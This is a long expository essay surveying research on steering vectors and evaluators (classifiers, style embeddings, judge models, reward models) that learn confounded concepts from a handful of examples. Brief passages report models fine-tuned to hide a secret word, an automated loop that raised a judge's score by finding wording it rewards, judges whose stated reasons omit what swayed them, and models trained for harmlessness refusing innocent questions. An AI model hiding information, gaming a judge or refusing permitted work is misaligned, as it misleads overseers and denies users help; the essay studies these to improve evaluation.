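The earlier version of the paper includes a test with changed topics, changed genres and safety-related prompts. Cohen's $d$ between the original and the perturbed vector averaged about 0.38 on these and 0.34 on the standard prompts, so changing the setting made little difference. But the added vectors were random, and a random direction is unlikely to represent anything specific, such as boats. An unwanted component of the woman's vector comes from a real property of her examples, so it is much more likely to produce a recognisable change on the right input.

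### Comparing the vector with known directions

If the woman suspects that her vector contains boats, she can build a separate vector for boats and calculate the cosine between the two. This worked for Xenos and colleagues, who knew which topic was overrepresented in their training sets.

She has to suspect boats first, though. She also needs a good direction for boats, which she would have to make from examples that could have their own confounds. If all her boat texts were short, a high cosine might come from shortness.

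A low cosine is also hard to interpret. Suppose $v_0$ is as long as $v$, is orthogonal to both $v$ and the direction for boats, and has no effect on the output. Adding $v_0$ to $v$ lowers the cosine with the boat direction by about 30% without changing the replies. A direction also doesn't have to resemble the activations it controls. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) describes a vector that changes whether a model calls an external tool. The direction that controlled this best was nearly orthogonal to the model's activations at the steps where the model called tools. It seemed to capture something about when the model defers to its context, not a stable concept of tool use.

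Projection onto the vocabulary doesn't require a suspect. At the end of a language model, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the last activation into a logit for each token. Multiplying the steering vector by the same matrix gives

$$s = W_U\, v$$

and the tokens with the highest scores in $s$ may hint at what the vector represents. Researchers call this way of reading activations the logit lens. For the boat notes, the list might include "harbour" and "mooring", and the woman would know at once that something was wrong. But the calculation skips all the layers between the steered one and the output. It also works best for concepts that have words of their own. A preference for short replies might appear as a higher score for the token that ends a text, but it is hard to think of any tokens that would reveal understatement.

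The logit lens can fail even when the answer is a single word. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The best existing interpretability method for this task, which relied on the logit lens, found the word 4% of the time. The comparison with steering vectors is imperfect, because these models had learned to hide the word and the activations came from ordinary prompts. Still, a tone of voice seems harder to identify this way than a single word.

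### Breaking the vector into features

Zhao and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to remove noise from steering vectors. The features of a sparse autoencoder often have a recognisable meaning, so it seems natural to feed it a steering vector and read off the features. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) tried this in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, using a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 2B.

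As a control, they used a vector of zeros, which contains no features. The autoencoder still found features in it, and they were nearly the same ones it found in the steering vector. The two vectors shared four of their five strongest features, and the strongest had a value of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros.

The cause lies in how the autoencoder computes its features:

$$f(a) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

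Here $a$ is the activation, $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned weights and constants, and $\sigma$ turns negative results into zero. The steering vector is much shorter than a normal activation, so the constants dominate. Making the vector longer doesn't solve this, because the autoencoder's constants compensate for a default part of normal activations that hardly depends on the text. A difference in means subtracts that part out, so the constants have nothing to compensate for.

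A second problem is that a steering vector can work by reducing a feature, but the autoencoder can't give a feature a negative value. Of the features that were active on either set of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative set, so the vector should contain a negative amount of them, but the autoencoder gave them a value of zero. In one case it also gave a positive value to a feature that was rarely active on either set, because that feature points almost opposite to one the vector reduces. The woman's vector probably includes a good deal of "less gushing", which the autoencoder might leave out and replace with something irrelevant.

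Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the positive and negative activations first and then subtracting the features, which avoids both problems. Zhao and colleagues select features with this kind of comparison, but their modest gains in steering don't show that the features' labels are correct. People usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, which is again a guess from examples, and they could easily label a feature "boats" when it responds to brief messages from sailors.

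One could also try to learn vectors that each correspond to a single concept from the start. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) works out what this requires. Let $a_j$ be the true direction for concept $j$. If a method recovers the directions except for their order and scale, each concept gets its own steering vector. If it recovers them only up to an unknown linear mixture $L$, the learned vectors are

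$$\hat v_k = \sum_j L_{jk}\, a_j$$

and any of them may change every concept. One vector might make texts understated and short, and another understated and long. To undo the mixture, a researcher needs pairs of examples that differ in just one concept, for each of the concepts. The boat notes contain no such pairs.

### Asking a model what the vector means

The newest of these methods is to train a language model to describe activations in words. Karvonen and colleagues call such a model an activation oracle. It is a copy of the model under study with a LoRA adapter, and its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a text is positive. At each placeholder, a program adds the vector $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$:

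$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The formula rescales every vector to the length of $h$, so an oracle can accept a single activation or the difference between two. The oracles were trained on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes/no questions about texts, and tasks that involved using a passage's activations to predict the words before or after it.

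On the hidden words, an oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best interpretability baseline. On another task, where models followed secret instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. These are advances on hard tests, but the oracle still got most of the hidden words wrong.

A third test is closer to the woman's problem because its input was a difference between activations. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on risky financial advice, risky advice about extreme sports or bad medical advice. They ran each model and its original on the same harmless prompt and gave the oracle the difference in activations. The oracle could often identify the subject of the training data, about as well as existing tools. But both models received the same prompt, so its content largely cancelled out. The boat notes and the long raves differ in subject, length and tone, and an oracle's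 description might include any of these differences or none.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. For the woman, "an informal personal message" would be too generic because it fits all of her candidate concepts. The oracle's stated confidence may not help either, because in the paper the internal direction for expressing confidence was almost unrelated to the direction for being correct. The paper also describes a method that reduces invented answers by sampling several answers and keeping only those with enough agreement.

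The vector may still represent boats even if the oracle doesn't mention them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, and finds that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. The woman could check for this by making a vector from texts in which she has deliberately confounded the target concept with boats, then asking the oracle about it. She could also test whether the oracle confidently describes a random vector. It may well do so, because the rescaling makes even a tiny, meaningless vector as long as any other.

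Suppose it passes both checks and describes her vector as "short, understated messages about boats". That would describe her six notes well and give her a strong reason to look for better contrast examples. She still couldn't predict from it whether the letter to the landlord will mention boats, because that part of the vector may affect the later layers on one request and have no effect on the next.

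## Which concept does an evaluator take from the same examples?

If the woman builds a classifier, a similarity score and a judge model from the same twelve texts, the three may measure different things because they have different inductive biases. A classifier uses whatever separates the two sets most easily, while a similarity score gives most weight to whatever its embedding represents strongly. A judge model has to infer a rule from the examples in its prompt, and it is more likely to infer some rules than others.

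### What a classifier finds easiest

Even a classifier that reads the same activations as the steering vector can end up with a different mixture of concepts. Take linear discriminant analysis, one of the simplest methods, which scores a text by a weighted sum of its features. If the features vary independently within each set, the weight of feature $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{d_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two sets' averages and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation within a set. A difference in means uses only $d_i$. The classifier also rewards consistency, so a feature that hardly varies within each set can outweigh one with an equally large but less regular difference.

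In the earlier toy case, the exemplars and contrast examples differed by 1.6 in understatement, 4 in shortness and 4 in boats. Suppose the standard deviations within each set are 0.4, 1 and 0.5. The classifier's weights are then 10, 4 and 16. It gives boats four times the weight of shortness, while the steering vector has equal amounts of both. If the halfway point scores zero, the boat notes average $+48$ and the long raves $-48$. The classifier accepts the ecstatic regatta report, which scores $+16$, and rejects the calm letter about the boiler, which scores $-32$.

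Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how far real style classifiers rely on content. They used English translations of the Bible, which express the same passages in different styles, and trained classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa to tell two translations apart. They varied how many passages the two translations had in common in the training data, and described this overlap by

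$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

Here $C$ is the passage and $S$ is the translation. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and $I(C;S)$ is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. At $\alpha = 0$, every passage appears in only one translation, so content alone identifies the translation. At $\alpha = 1$, every passage appears in both, so only style can distinguish them.

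| Overlap in training | Accuracy when the test data has the same overlap | Accuracy when the translations share all test passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| 0.2 | 94.7% | 65.4% |
| 0.4 | 91.5% | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 89.5% | 81.8% |
| 0.8 | 87.8% | 86.7% |
| 1.0 | 86.7% | 86.7% |

The classifier that scored best on data like its training data did little better than guessing (50%) once content no longer helped. It could have learned style, since the same kind of classifier reached about 87% when style was the only cue available, but content was easier to use.

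Liu and colleagues also tested whether they could use the classifiers' internal representations to match different translations of the same passage. This worked more than 70% of the time when there was no overlap in training, and less than 10% of the time when there was full overlap. All the classifiers started from RoBERTa, which already represented content well. They lost this information gradually, and only to the extent that it didn't help with the training labels.

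$\alpha$ is 0 for the subject of the woman's twelve texts, because you can tell which set a text belongs to by whether it is about boats. If she replaced three of the six raves with gushing texts about boats, $\alpha$ would rise to about 0.69. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because Liu and colleagues counted only identical passages as shared content. Their study also covers one type of classifier and one book, so its exact numbers may not carry over to letters.

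### What an embedding weighs most

A classifier learns from her contrast examples, but a typical similarity score compares the output only with the exemplars, so neither the raves nor a better set of contrast examples would affect it. The network that computes the embedding already determines how much each property affects the score.

Suppose an embedding represents subject with strength 6, and tone and length with strength 1 each. The regatta report then has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the average boat note, and the calm letter has a similarity of 0.16. If tone has the strength of 6 instead, the same six notes give the letter a similarity of 0.97 and the regatta report 0.67.

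Many researchers have tried to build embeddings of the second kind. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, tested 40 models on a large collection of style tasks. One task, order alignment, tests whether an embedding matches texts by style. A variant of it includes a distractor that shares the topic but not the style. In the woman's case, the embedding would have to place a boat note closer to the calm letter than to the regatta report.

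| Embedding | How it was made | Order alignment | Finding texts by the same author |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleDistance | synthetic pairs that separate style from topic | 44.0 | 49.6 |
| CISR | same author, different topics | 33.8 | 45.9 |
| LUAR-CRUD | same author, any topic | 19.8 | 77.6 |
| E5-large-v2 | similarity of meaning | 15.8 | 49.9 |

Wegmann and colleagues developed the CISR embedding to reduce the influence of topic. LUAR-CRUD is by far the best of these four at finding an author's other texts, but it is not much better at order alignment than an embedding designed to capture meaning. Sensitivity to topic can help an embedding find an author's texts but hurts it in order alignment, although both tasks are supposed to measure style.

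StyleDistance would be better than LUAR-CRUD for the boat notes, but it may not remove topic completely. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) uses the term "content-confound problem" for the tendency to tie authors to their topics. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026) models an author's style from about 50 documents, using embeddings designed to separate style from topic. The method still performed worse on Reddit communities held out from training, and the paper acknowledges that its author models may partly encode topic or community.

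Removing topic would also leave features of style other than understatement. Short sentences, sparse punctuation and missing pronouns are all part of style, and the boat notes probably have all three. The shortness is incidental to the woman's concept, but an embedding of style is likely to represent it. It might therefore give the telegram about the exploding boiler a fairly high score, even though it would no longer mistakenly give the regatta report one.

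### Sixteen examples and two possible rules

A judge model is more flexible than an embedding because it can use different features for different prompts. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested which feature a language model uses when two features fit its examples equally well. A judge that sees labelled examples and then classifies a new text is doing the same task, although the study wasn't specifically about judge models.

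Each prompt contained 16 examples, eight labelled 1 and eight labelled 0. In one version, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either sentiment or source. The researchers tested the model on 1,200 texts for which the two features would give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. They ran each experiment with three random sets of examples and averaged the results.

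If $f(x)$ is the model's answer for text $x$ and $h(x)$ is the answer that a feature $h$ would give, the model's accuracy on that feature is the share of test texts on which the two answers match:

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of test texts with } f(x) = h(x)}{\text{number of test texts}}$$

Since the features disagree on every test text, each answer matches exactly one of them, and the two accuracies add up to 1. A value of 0.5 means the model has no overall preference. Neither answer is wrong, because the examples don't determine which feature the label stands for, so $h$-accuracy measures the model's preference and not its competence.

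The researchers tested two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions. In most cases, both classified reviews by sentiment far more often than by the competing feature. Text-davinci-002 went by sentiment rather than length on 98.6% of the tests, and rather than the final punctuation mark on 99.1%. Davinci's results were almost the same, except when sentiment competed with the source of the review, where it went by sentiment on 56.1% of the tests and by source on 43.9%.

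This matters for the boat notes because sentiment may be a rival concept that the woman hasn't noticed. The notes about hitting a pier and finding water in the cabin report bad news, whereas the rave about the wedding cake is positive. If the other notes also report mishaps, a judge could conclude that she wants texts about things going wrong. It would then accept "Boiler exploded! Total catastrophe!", which is neither understated nor about boats.

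On other tasks the two models had different preferences. When the examples fitted both the logical relation between two sentences and the genre of the text, davinci went by genre on 88.5% of the tests, while text-davinci-002 went by the logical relation on 65.9%. For toxic comments, neither model had a clear preference overall. So two judge models can receive the same examples and measure different concepts.

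### Changing the judge's preference

Si and colleagues then tried to make the models use the other feature. They replaced half of the examples with disambiguating ones, or changed the labels from 0 and 1 to meaningful words such as "short" and "long". In other prompts they added an instruction that named the feature, or a short explanation after each example. The table shows the percentage of tests on which text-davinci-002 used the intended feature when sentiment was the rival feature.

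| Intended feature | No help | Disambiguating examples | Label words | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the review | 7.6 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 | 73.6 |
| Length | 1.4 | 23.9 | 72.3 | 18.9 | 57.4 |
| Final punctuation | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.4 | about 15 | 49.5 |

The most striking result is for punctuation, where eight of the 16 examples contradicted sentiment but the model still went by sentiment 98% of the time. A single contradiction would eliminate sentiment from a version space, but a judge model with a strong enough preference for a concept can keep using it even when half of the examples contradict it.

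Across all the tasks, each kind of help raised text-davinci-002's average accuracy on the less natural feature by 21 to 34 points. Instructions lowered davinci's average accuracy on that feature by 2.4 points. Users need help most when the model favours a different feature from the one they intend, but help worked best when the model had no strong preference or already favoured the intended feature.

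Label words, instructions and explanations require words for the target. The woman could label her texts "understated" and "gushing", and that might well be enough. Someone whose target is a friend's particular manner, and who has no name for it, can only use disambiguating examples. The table suggests that these are very effective when the intended feature is natural to the judge, but can be almost useless when it isn't.

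Both models are long obsolete, and a current model would probably make much better use of eight clear examples. The closest recent experiment is in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026), which used models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. For each of two tasks, it compared examples that fit several rules with examples that point to one. Both models were more accurate with the clearer examples, and the advantage generally grew as the number of examples increased from two to eight. Ambiguity therefore still matters at these sizes, but the comparison doesn't show which of the competing rules the models preferred. Cho and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o, is also newer than GPT-3, and it too seemed to rely partly on topic.

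*In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) notes that researchers have studied length bias widely in trained classifiers but largely ignored it for examples in a prompt. The GPT-3 results suggest that a judge would be less likely than a classifier to mistake "short" for the target concept, at least when a more meaningful feature is available.

A judge may differ from a classifier even if both start from the same language model. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen and Chaudhry, 2025) compared models given the same information either in the prompt or through further training. Overall, the models generalised more flexibly from the prompt, with some exceptions. The results show that the two methods have different inductive biases, but not which is better for tone, because the tests involved facts and logical deductions,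 such as reversing a relation.

### People and ambiguous examples

Human raters have these problems too, because people have preferences of their own. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) asked people and models to label simple sentences X or Y. Each sentence had two features that could determine the label. For instance, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions an animal and an outdoor location.

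In the first experiment, participants saw two sentences whose labels fitted both features, then a third for which the features implied different labels. If the instructions didn't name the feature, participants could only guess, and on most tasks about half their answers were right. But when the features were whether a sentence contained a negation and whether it contained a proper noun, they were right 100% of the time if negation was the hidden rule. Apparently they all assumed that "not" was the important word, a preference the models didn't share.

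Probably fewer than ten people did each task, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the direction is plausible. People who always assume negation would be wrong every time the hidden rule was the proper noun. They would also all agree, so agreement between raters wouldn't reveal the mistake.

In the second experiment, participants labelled 20 sentences and saw the correct answer after each. The features now varied independently, so an ideal learner would soon identify the rule. The best model, text-davinci-002, did better than the people, but neither came close to the ideal learner. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the result superhuman, because the human participants were online contractors who may have got tired or distracted.

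They also found that a model can learn to handle ambiguous examples better. They fine-tuned davinci on 272 sets of examples in which two features competed, then tested it on new features. This closed the gap to text-davinci-002. Fine-tuning on similar sets in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. So a judge's ability to use disambiguating examples depends partly on whether it needed such examples during training.

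This kind of ambiguity can also arise by accident. In another test, the model had to write commands to create storage space for named users. Both examples used Japanese names and a data centre in Japan. When a user's name was not Japanese, the model sometimes kept the Japanese location and sometimes chose another. It changed the location more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. One more example with a name of the same origin almost eliminated the problem.

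### The Gavagai Benchmark

Ogata and colleagues used images to compare different kinds of evaluator on the same examples, which none of the experiments above did. They generated pictures of animals that combine a shape, a skin texture and a pattern, such as a horse with sheep's wool and tiger stripes. Each problem has one positive image, one to five contrast images and eight test images, two of which belong to the concept.

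The contrast images determine the concept. If they show other animals with the same wool and stripes as the horse, the concept must be the horse's shape, provided that only one attribute counts. The researchers used the same positive image and test images three times, changing only the contrast images so that the concept was shape, texture or pattern. An evaluator that ignored the contrast images would give the same eight answers each time, even though the correct answers change.

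The similarity scores came from three image encoders, networks that turn an image into an embedding. An encoder accepted a test image if the image's similarity to the positive image was higher than its average similarity to the contrast images. The judge-style models received the labelled images in a prompt and answered "positive" or "negative". The figures are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of positive images accepted and the share of negative images rejected, so guessing gives 0.5.

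| Evaluator | Overall | Shape | Texture | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (encoder) | 0.608 | 0.721 | 0.561 | 0.541 |
| DINOv2 (encoder) | 0.608 | 0.746 | 0.530 | 0.547 |
| SigLIP (encoder) | 0.615 | 0.703 | 0.603 | 0.539 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra (judge) | 0.886 | 0.938 | 0.907 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (judge) | 0.904 | 0.962 | 0.929 | 0.820 |

The encoders did far better when the concept was shape. They compared more than shape, because an encoder that accepted exactly the test images with the right shape would score only 0.33 on texture and pattern. Subtracting the similarity to the contrast images evidently reduced their preference for shape, but not enough to make them useful for texture or pattern.

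Both commercial judges did much better, but their prompt named shape, texture and pattern and explained that exactly one of them mattered. Without this information, Gemini 4 Argon's score fell from 0.904 to 0.748 and GPT-6.1 Terra's from 0.886 to 0.714. Part of the drop may be unavoidable. If combinations of attributes are allowed, "horse with wool" can fit the examples just as well as "horse", and the right answers for the two positive test images are no longer certain.

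A judge isn't necessarily better than a similarity score. Most of the open-weight judges scored between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the helpful prompt, and many did worse than the encoders.

The main results don't apply directly to text. They don't show that text embeddings rely more on topic than tone, as image encoders rely more on shape than texture, although the results for LUAR-CRUD point that way. They also aren't evidence that a judge would recognise understatement 90% of the time. Shape, texture and pattern have definite values that are easy to name, while a tone comes in degrees and may have no name. The woman also has no list of the attributes that might matter, so she couldn't give the judge one.

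More importantly, a high score means that the judge can use contrast examples that point to a single concept, but the woman's twelve texts include no contrast examples. Even a judge with a perfect score would have to guess which shared feature of the texts matters, and its guess would depend on the kind of preference that Si and colleagues measured.

To separate errors of vision from errors of reasoning, Ogata and colleagues also gave 16 open-weight models correct written descriptions of every image, listing attributes such as the animal, its texture and its pattern. Ten of the models still scored only 0.46 to 0.69. When the researchers told them the rule as well, all but one applied it almost perfectly. So these models often failed to infer a rule they could follow, even from short, accurate lists of attributes.

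They had particular trouble combining evidence from different examples. With written descriptions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.954 when a single contrast example could rule out both rival attributes, but 0.717 when it needed two examples, each ruling out one. In the image version, the two commercial judges did nearly as well on the second kind of problem as on the first, so stronger models may not have this weakness.

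### Asking the judge for its rule

Unlike a classifier or an embedding, a judge can answer questions. The woman could ask it what the boat notes have in common, but its answer may not match the rule it applies. Tamkin and colleagues asked two models to name the hidden feature after they had seen all 20 sentences. The models had labelled the sentences well, but they only sometimes named the feature correctly for religious leaders and proper nouns, and they struggled with the other four features. The samples were small, and newer models are probably better at this.

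A judge's stated reasons can also omit things that affect its decisions. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad and Rohban (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of answers that carried irrelevant labels. Both models favoured answers labelled as new over those labelled as old. They also favoured answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an unspecified human, and favoured both over answers attributed to a language model. The reasons they gave didn't mention the labels' influence. Naming the criterion for the judge may not solve this completely, because judges often confuse criteria, such as fluency and relevance (*Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, 2025).

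A safer approach is to make the judge write down a rule before it classifies anything. Ogata and colleagues had the model do this in separate steps. It proposes up to five candidate rules and checks each against the labelled examples. The model then takes the rule that fits the most examples and applies it to new images in a further call, without seeing the examples again. This raised the score of Qwen3-VL 32B from 0.551 to 0.693. Reasoning through everything in one go raised it only to 0.595.

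If the woman used this method, she could read the rule that the judge had tried to apply. But "understated", "short" and "about boats" all fit her twelve texts perfectly, so they would tie, and the method breaks ties in favour of whichever rule the model listed first.

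## What does a score mean when the steered and measured concepts differ?

Suppose the woman steers her assistant, gives it 100 ordinary requests such as the letter to her landlord, and runs her evaluator on the replies. The score is the share of replies that the evaluator accepts. She wants the true rate, which is the share that are understated. How close the score is to the true rate depends on which concepts the vector and the evaluator have learned.

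| Case | Steered concept | Measured concept | Score | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three concepts coincide | understated | understated | high | high |
| Vector right, evaluator wrong | understated | short | low | high |
| Vector wrong, evaluator right | short | understated | low | low |
| Both wrong in different ways | short | about boats | low | low |
| Both wrong in the same way | short | short | high | low |

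The table applies when steering is strong and the two concepts rarely occur together in the replies. If every request asked for a two-line answer, an evaluator that tracks length would give a high score regardless of the vector's effect.

After a low score, the researcher can't tell whether the vector or the evaluator is at fault, and she may throw away a good vector. But she will probably read some of the replies to find out what went wrong. A high score gives her less reason to read them. If the vector and the evaluator both track length instead of the intended concept, the score is as high as in a complete success, and it stays high when she repeats the test with new requests.

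This would not be much of a coincidence, because the vector and the evaluator come from the same twelve texts and can both pick up the same confound. Tuning makes it more likely, because if she tries several layers and multipliers and keeps the vector with the highest score, she selects for whatever the evaluator measures. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic loop that kept revising an AI agent to raise its score from a judge model. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the loop found wording that the judge rewarded, and the scores alone looked the same as they would after a real improvement.

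*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* describes a vector and a test that are wrong in the same way. A small Llama model labelled every pair of sentences "entailment". The researchers steered it only on pairs whose correct label was "contradiction", and its accuracy on them rose from 0% to 100%. That test can't distinguish better reasoning from a tendency to answer "contradiction", which is what the vector had produced. On pairs whose correct label was "entailment", steering reduced the model's accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4%.

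### How far apart can the score and the true rate be?

Suppose an evaluator is meant to detect understatement but counts every short reply as understated and every long reply as not. Of 100 steered replies, 90 are short. Thirty of the short replies are understated, and none of the long ones are. The score is then 90%, but the true rate of understatement is 30%.

Another vector could have the two counts swapped. Of its 100 replies, 90 are understated, and 30 of those are also short. The other 10 are neither. Its score is 30% and its true rate is 90%. If she chose between the two vectors by score, she would choose the one that produces fewer understated replies.

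Write $E$ for the evaluator accepting a reply and $T$ for the reply being understated. The evaluator can make two kinds of mistake, and they move the score in opposite directions:

$$P(E) - P(T) = P(E \text{ and not } T) - P(T \text{ and not } E)$$

The total rate of disagreement, $P(E \neq T)$, is the sum of the same two terms. A difference between two nonnegative numbers can't exceed their sum, so

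$$|P(E) - P(T)| \le P(E \neq T)$$

where all the probabilities are shares of the steered replies. In both examples the evaluator is wrong about 60 replies, always in the same direction, so the score is off by the full 60 points.

When mistakes go both ways, they can cancel out. If 50 replies are short and gushing and the other 50 are long and understated, the score and the true rate are both 50%, even though the evaluator is wrong about every reply. The average is accurate, but she can't use the evaluator to choose which reply to send.

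The inequality holds for any two sets of yes/no verdicts, including those of two evaluators. *Genesis Steering* (2026) compared a judge model with a search for stock refusal phrases on 28,400 replies that steered models gave to harmless requests. The two methods agreed on 85.2% of the replies and disagreed on 14.8%. The judge classified 46.3% as refusals and the phrase search classified 34.4%, so their rates differed by 11.9 points, less than the 14.8% disagreement. These figures imply that only the judge classified about 13.4% of the replies as refusals, and only the phrase search classified about 1.5%. The judge probably counted more refusals because a model can refuse without using a stock phrase.

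Judges can also report similar average gains while disagreeing on individual comparisons. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), two judges put the gain from the main steering method at 15.25% and 15.42%. But over all 7,200 comparisons in the study, they gave the same verdict (steered, unsteered or tie) only 59.2% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.393.

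### The same evaluator on two sets of replies

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, relates the two rates in another way:

$$P(E) = q_1\,P(T) + (1-q_0)\,\big(1-P(T)\big)$$

The sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of truly understated replies that the evaluator accepts, and the specificity $q_0$ is the share of other replies that it rejects. With the first vector, the evaluator accepts all 30 understated replies but rejects only 10 of the other 70, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 14%. With the second vector, it accepts 30 of the 90 understated replies and rejects all 10 others, so its sensitivity is 33% and its specificity is 100%. The evaluator applies the same rule both times, and the rates differ because the replies do.

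Fiedler found a real reversal of this kind in judgments of factual answers. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but in the raw verdicts of two judge models it scored 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. With separate error rates for each model, the same correction gave estimates too uncertain to be useful. A different method, which also used labelled answers from each model, correctly showed Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

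The first correction solves the formula for the true rate:

$$P(T) = \frac{P(E) + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this estimator and shows that it can stay unbiased when the evaluated texts differ from the labelled ones. That requires the evaluator's error rates to be the same on both sets of texts, and here they differ. The length evaluator makes no mistakes on the woman's twelve original texts, so $q_0 = q_1 = 1$ and the corrected score for the first vector is still 90%. With the error rates from that vector's actual replies, the formula gives 30%.

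### Agreement on the exemplars

The evaluator's agreement with her on the twelve texts doesn't estimate $P(E \neq T)$ either. She built the evaluator from those texts, so it could agree with her on all of them by memorising them. Short and understated also always go together in the twelve texts, unlike in the steered replies, so an evaluator that tracks length would make no errors on them.

Holding some examples back solves only the first problem. Suppose she draws ten more texts independently from the same sources, keeps them out of the evaluator, and finds that it agrees with her on all ten. If its disagreement rate on such texts is $d$, the chance of this result is $(1-d)^{10}$. That chance falls to 5% when

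$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

so at 95% confidence the disagreement rate could still be as high as about 26%. To bring the limit below 5%, she would need 59 examples without a disagreement.

Even then, the limit applies only to texts drawn the same way. A thousand more boat notes and long raves would lower the limit to 0.3%, but the evaluator would still be wrong about 60% of the first vector's replies.

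An evaluator can agree with people more closely on the examples used to adjust it than on new texts of the same kind. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tuned a judge's prompt on 540 labelled items, then tested several judge models on 108 new items chosen by the same scheme. One judge's agreement with people, measured by a weighted kappa, fell from 0.555 to 0.350 on the new items, while another's barely changed, from 0.712 to 0.711.

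### Underspecification

Researchers knew before steering vectors that models can agree on familiar data and differ elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Arbitrary details, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting weights, then determine which model the procedure returns.

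One of their examples is a simulated epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of about $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious, so early data can determine this difference but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$. But in the standard model they used, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 5% in the second.

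They also trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in their random seeds. All scored close to 75.9% on ordinary test images. For types of object that appear in both datasets, two copies gave different labels to 24.5% of the ordinary images and 50.9% of the images in ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings. Copies of a larger model with more pre-training disagreed less often, but their rate still rose from 9.4% on ordinary images to 25.3% on ObjectNet. Some of the increase probably reflects harder images, since classifiers that make more mistakes have more chances to differ. But the copies' accuracies on ObjectNet also varied more than random errors would explain, so some copies had learned systematically better rules than others.

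The rival rules are easier to see in language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. They scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on test data like the training data, and any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average.

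McCoy and colleagues then used sentence pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". A model that relies on shared words will wrongly conclude that the second follows from the first. Across runs, accuracy on these swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Results in most of the test's other categories were fairly consistent, so unfamiliar data doesn't always separate the runs, but it did when word overlap and grammar led to different answers.

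### Judges and reward models on optimised text

A reward model is an evaluator trained on human preferences and used to train a language model or select among its outputs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, with similar accuracy on held-out data within each group. When one reward model picked the best of several responses, it rated its picks much higher than the others did. Two reward models pretrained with different random seeds picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time. As a language model was trained further against one reward model, the reward models' rankings of responses diverged more.

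*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) shows the same split, in this case between being harmless and refusing. Language models trained heavily for harmlessness began to refuse innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while another reward model, not used in training, gave them low ones. The problem didn't arise on a second dataset, where the requests were harmful and refusing was correct. On those requests, "harmless" and "refuses" describe the same responses, much as "understated" and "short" do in the boat notes.

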